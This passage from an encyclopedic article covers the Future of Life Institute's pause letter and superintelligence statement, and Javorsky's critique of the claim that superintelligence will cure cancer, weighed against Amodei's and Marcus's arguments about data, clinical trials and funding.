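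Several other grants pay for research. One team is measuring how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, and another is working out how US agencies should weigh national security in antitrust cases against AI companies. The Center for AI Safety received money to commission research on safeguards that users can't easily strip out of open-weight models. If the research succeeds, it would remove one of the main objections to releasing such models. The Future of Life Institute summarises nine projects on the program's page, and none of them is building a public AI model or a loyal assistant.

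## Superintelligence, a pause and the promise to cure cancer: 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has twice called for holding back the most powerful AI, in its 2023 pause letter and its 2025 superintelligence statement. Javorsky signed the letter but has said little in public about either document. Her own contribution came in 2026, when she attacked one of the main arguments against slowing down, that superintelligence will cure cancer.

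### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the letter did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

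The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. According to TIME, the 2023 letter had not achieved its goal, and the organisers chose a more specific target because they thought superintelligence might be only one or two years away.

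*List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy of the pause letter's signatures, includes Javorsky's name, so she supported the pause. However, FLI warned that its explanations of the letter did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's announcement of the statement, does not quote her (Hardin, 2026). SpaceDaily covered the statement's launch, and five days after it FLI released its video of her on the risks and opportunities of AI. The timing alone does not show that she discussed the statement in the video.

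Javorsky came closest to addressing a ban on superintelligence in the 2026 interview with Tristan Harris. She said superintelligence carried systemic risks that narrow tools did not, so people could have the medical benefits of AI without accepting those risks. That is a reason to prefer narrow tools, but she did not say whether governments should ban superintelligence.

### Why the promise matters to the pause debate

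Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If superintelligence would cure it, a six-month pause might lead to nearly 5 million deaths, and only a very large risk could justify that. Harris said people who want faster AI development call such deaths the "invisible graveyard". In the US Senate, he had met people with cancer in the family who also hoped AI would cure it.

This calculation assumes that delaying AI by six months would delay the cure by six months. Javorsky (2026) disputed that assumption in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, arguing that intelligence is not the bottleneck. In her own work, she had seen new treatments held up by missing data, slow trials, regulation and money.

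She also wrote that the promise had gone largely unexamined, which is an exaggeration. Thomas (2024) had criticised it two years earlier in *"AI will cure cancer" misunderstands both AI and medicine*. But Thomas was responding to a talk show on which sceptics and enthusiasts disagreed about AI safety but all agreed that AI would cure cancer, so Javorsky was right that people often repeat the claim without question.

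### Why more intelligence may not be enough

Javorsky told IEEE Spectrum that the word "cure" was misleading because cancer is so complex. Different mutations drive it in different patients, and even the cells of a single tumour can differ from each other. Javorsky notes that biologists' list of "hallmarks", the features that cancers have in common, grew from 6 in 2000 to more than 14 in 2022. Instead of a cure, she hopes for personalised treatments that turn cancer into a condition people can live with.

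Variation makes a single cure for cancer unlikely, and Javorsky argues that a superintelligence would not know enough biology to design thousands of different treatments instead. Biology lacks the kind of known rules from which an AI can work out new results in mathematics and physics. Harris mentioned an example from mathematics, the problems left by Paul Erdős, some of which AI had recently solved.

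Javorsky says that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even if AI chips covered the Earth. This counts against the argument that a powerful enough computer could simulate the body because the body obeys the laws of physics, but it only rules out the most literal method. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein without simulating every movement of its atoms.

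AlphaFold could do this because it had decades of data. Scientists around the world had uploaded protein structures to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, with each protein's sequence (the order of its building blocks). AlphaFold learned from these examples how sequence relates to shape. Shape matters in medicine because a drug has to fit its target protein.

Cancer researchers have no comparable collection. The United States has no national database that combines the genetic and imaging data its hospitals already collect. Javorsky adds that hospitals keep electronic records mainly for billing, and that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. An AI trained on the published literature would also learn its errors.

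She thinks AI companies take credit for progress that came from specialised tools or from ordinary research. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* gives the example of a cancer vaccine that technology enthusiasts on X presented as a discovery made with AI. Its first human trials had started in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Even promising treatments usually fail in patients. Javorsky joked that this was "the best time in human history to be a mouse", because researchers can cure so many cancers in mice. She told Harris that over 90% of those treatments fail in people, and her summary of the essay puts the figure at 97%. The higher figure is close to the failure rate in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019), which estimates that only 3.4% of cancer drug programmes entering human trials end in approval. Some of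 those programmes stop for commercial reasons, so the rate doesn't only reflect how badly mice predict human results.

The last obstacle Javorsky describes is money. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them, which leaves the manufacturer with few sales. Her example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI. Patients still can't get it six years later, and she blames the market rather than the science. But halicin's early success was in the laboratory and in mice, so by her own argument nobody yet knows how well it would work in people.

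Antibiotics are also a poor guide to cancer, because successful cancer drugs make a lot of money. A better example from the essay, which Marcus quotes in *F Cancer*, is the cancer drug tanespimycin. It was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was hard to justify. A more intelligent AI might have found a cheaper way to make it, but could not have extended the patent.

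### The COVID vaccine as a test

Harris asked Javorsky about an obvious counterexample, the COVID vaccines, which scientists developed in less than a year. He thought many people imagined superintelligence doing the same for every disease. She gave three reasons why COVID was different.

- The vaccine was aimed at a virus, whereas cancer grows from the patient's own cells. Medicine has a much better record against infections.
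- People who caught COVID usually showed symptoms within 7 to 10 days, so researchers could soon compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Cancer trials often need to follow patients for five or six years.
- Scientists had already spent more than a decade developing and testing the mRNA technology behind the vaccine.

Harris added that it was easy to find volunteers during a pandemic that had shut down the world.

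Her most important point is about trials. If a cancer drug takes five years to discover and eight years to test in people, an AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from 13 years to eight. That would be valuable, but far from a cure within months.

Trials can be shorter, however, when a drug has a large effect, because its benefit becomes clear sooner and in fewer patients. Imatinib, a drug for one type of leukaemia, went from its first human trial in 1998 to US approval in 2001. If AI could find more drugs that work as well as imatinib, testing would speed up too.

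The decade of earlier mRNA research can also support either side. Javorsky uses it to show that the vaccine was not really a nine-month project. Someone who expects a lot from AI would say that AI could shorten this kind of preparatory research.

### Does AI take money away from cancer research?

In her best-known comparison, Javorsky writes that private markets will spend a projected $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026. The National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United States, had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025, or 1.3% of that amount.

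The arithmetic is right, but the two figures measure different things. The first covers a whole industry's spending, including data centres that also run products people already use. The second is the budget of one government agency and leaves out drug companies, charities and other countries. The comparison shows how much investors expect from AI, but it greatly understates how much the world spends on cancer.

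It also doesn't show that one kind of spending reduces the other. Javorsky says investors have moved money from biotechnology to AI. As evidence, she told Harris that venture funding for new biotech ideas was at a 10-year low, while the essay refers to a 20-year low in biotech's share of funding. Some investors probably switched, but Congress sets the National Cancer Institute's budget, and a company that cancelled a data centre would not necessarily spend the money on medicine.

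Fortune's *The U.S. just bet $1 billion that AI supercomputers can turn most* (2025) described an American AI project that aims to make most cancers manageable within eight years. The scientist Trey Ideker told the magazine that AI and big data could make a "massive dent" in cancer by then, but that AI would not solve it alone, and Javorsky would probably agree.

### Her alternative

*The Roadmap Forward* sets out three kinds of work that Javorsky wants to fund. In 2024 she preferred narrow AI because it would spread power more widely, and in the roadmap she argues that it is also the faster way to help patients.

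She would first expand the AI tools that researchers already use to design drugs, predict whether a compound is toxic, detect tumours early and run trials. She told Harris that small start-ups and universities, not large companies, were building the tools she had described. Her roadmap contradicts this by listing Pfizer, Merck, Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Nvidia among the builders.

She would also put more money into promising areas of cancer medicine. Some of these need no AI, such as reducing smoking and giving more people the vaccines against HPV and hepatitis B. Others would make existing treatments affordable. CAR-T therapy, which uses modified immune cells to attack a cancer, costs around $500,000 when a laboratory makes it from each patient's own cells. Javorsky hopes using donor cells could bring this down to $10,000 to $20,000.

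Finally, she lists ten obstacles that limit what AI can do, including poor data, weak incentives to cure people and slow regulation. One remedy is to measure healthy people over many years, as the UK Biobank has done with 500,000 volunteers. Another is to find biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that show early whether a treatment is working. She calls this the most valuable technical problem in medicine because solving it could make decade-long trials much shorter.

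Biomarkers also weaken her claim that nobody can compress biological time. Researchers would still have to follow patients through the disease at least once to confirm that a biomarker predicts the outcome, as she admits. After that, trials could be faster, and a more capable AI might well help find the biomarkers.

The roadmap does not give a total cost or rank its dozens of proposals, and Javorsky calls it deliberately incomplete. She goes too far in saying that narrow tools avoid systemic risks, because software for designing proteins could help someone make a more dangerous virus. Even if she is right about cancer, that only removes an argument against a pause. The case for a pause depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be, and she and Harris mostly took the danger for granted.

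### Checking the figures on survival and knowledge

Javorsky told Harris that "the survival rate" was almost the same as when her father died over a decade earlier. Her essay makes clear that she meant the rate for oesophageal cancer, the kind her father had, though a listener could easily think she meant all cancers. Five-year survival was about 20% in the table she read in 2011 and 21.9% in the one she checked 14 years later.

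The figures for cancer as a whole are much better. *Cancer Statistics, 2025*, from the American Cancer Society, reported that the US death rate from cancer fell by 34% between 1991 and 2022. Five-year survival rose from 49% in the mid-1970s to 69%. Javorsky's statement in the roadmap that mortality has "barely budged" since the 1970s is therefore wrong. But part of the improvement came from people smoking less, which supports her view that progress does not depend only on cleverer research.

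She also says that drug approvals have stayed flat for decades. But by its own count, the FDA approved about twice as many new drugs a year in the decade to 2024 as in the 2000s. That growth is still slower than the growth in computing power.

Her figure for medical knowledge is the weakest. She says knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020. The Center for Humane Technology added a correction to Harris's episode, tracing the claim to a 2011 paper that gives no method for it. The 2020 figure must therefore have been a forecast. It is also implausible, because anything that doubles every 73 days grows 32-fold in a year. Javorsky's argument doesn't depend on the figure, since it requires only that scientists have more ideas than they can test.

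The same correction contradicts her statement that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease. Doctors can cure hepatitis C and have effectively cured some types of leukaemia. The leukaemia cures are more relevant here because they show that a cure is a reasonable goal for at least some cancers.

### Amodei's case for faster progress

Dario Amodei set out the opposing view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) reproduces the passage where he predicted that such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later compared them to a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate.

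His main argument is that a few big discoveries, which he estimated at about one a year, drive most progress in biology. The same small group of researchers often makes several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, so a large supply of exceptional talent should produce many more such discoveries.

This is a good answer to Javorsky's point that the world already has more scientists than it can equip. If exceptional insight is the scarce resource, a surplus of ordinary researchers proves little. She could reply that big discoveries also take a long time to reach patients. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen stretches of DNA, but regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until 2023.

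Amodei accepts that there are limits to what intelligence can do. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes him naming data, the speed of the physical world and biological complexity as the main difficulties. In a bilingual edition of his essay, *翻译*, he also says that experiments on people often take years. He was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Javorsky criticises companies for assuming that computing power alone can overcome such obstacles, but Amodei does not assume this. The two largely agree on the obstacles but disagree about how far a much more intelligent system could get around them.

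Clinical trials are the clearest example. Amodei has since suggested that they might take only about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, called this a common but flawed idea, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier. An excellent drug can get through trials quickly, as imatinib did, but one year would be fast even by that standard. It would also be too short to show whether a treatment for early cancer prevents the disease from returning a decade later.

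### Marcus's objection and the backlog of ideas

Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of today's AI, agreed with Javorsky about incentives and the difficulty of biology, but objected that she "downplays just how important getting the right algorithm is". He thinks beating cancer will require AI that can reason much better about chemistry, physics and biology. He quoted David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said current models were not particularly good at such problems because they had learned from human language.

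Marcus's objection challenges Javorsky's claim that today's tools are probably the most effective way to make progress. If he is right, better data and incentives will not be enough. But he doesn't support the AI companies either, because he doubts their current methods will produce the AI that medicine needs.

Better algorithms would also lengthen the queue for testing. Javorsky told Harris that AI was already flooding the system with new molecules, but there was only a limited number of patients and tumour samples to test them on.

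Transformer criticises the reply from supporters of superintelligence that billions of AI systems could run robotic laboratories and design better experiments, and so need fewer measurements. Robots could clear some of the laboratory backlog, but they could not create more patients for trials or make a slow tumour grow faster.

The backlog also affects how much a pause would delay new treatments. If laboratories already have more ideas than they can test, a six-month halt in training new models would leave them with plenty to do and might cause little delay. A pause would delay more treatments if the next models were much better at choosing which ideas to test, because the same number of trials would then produce more working drugs.
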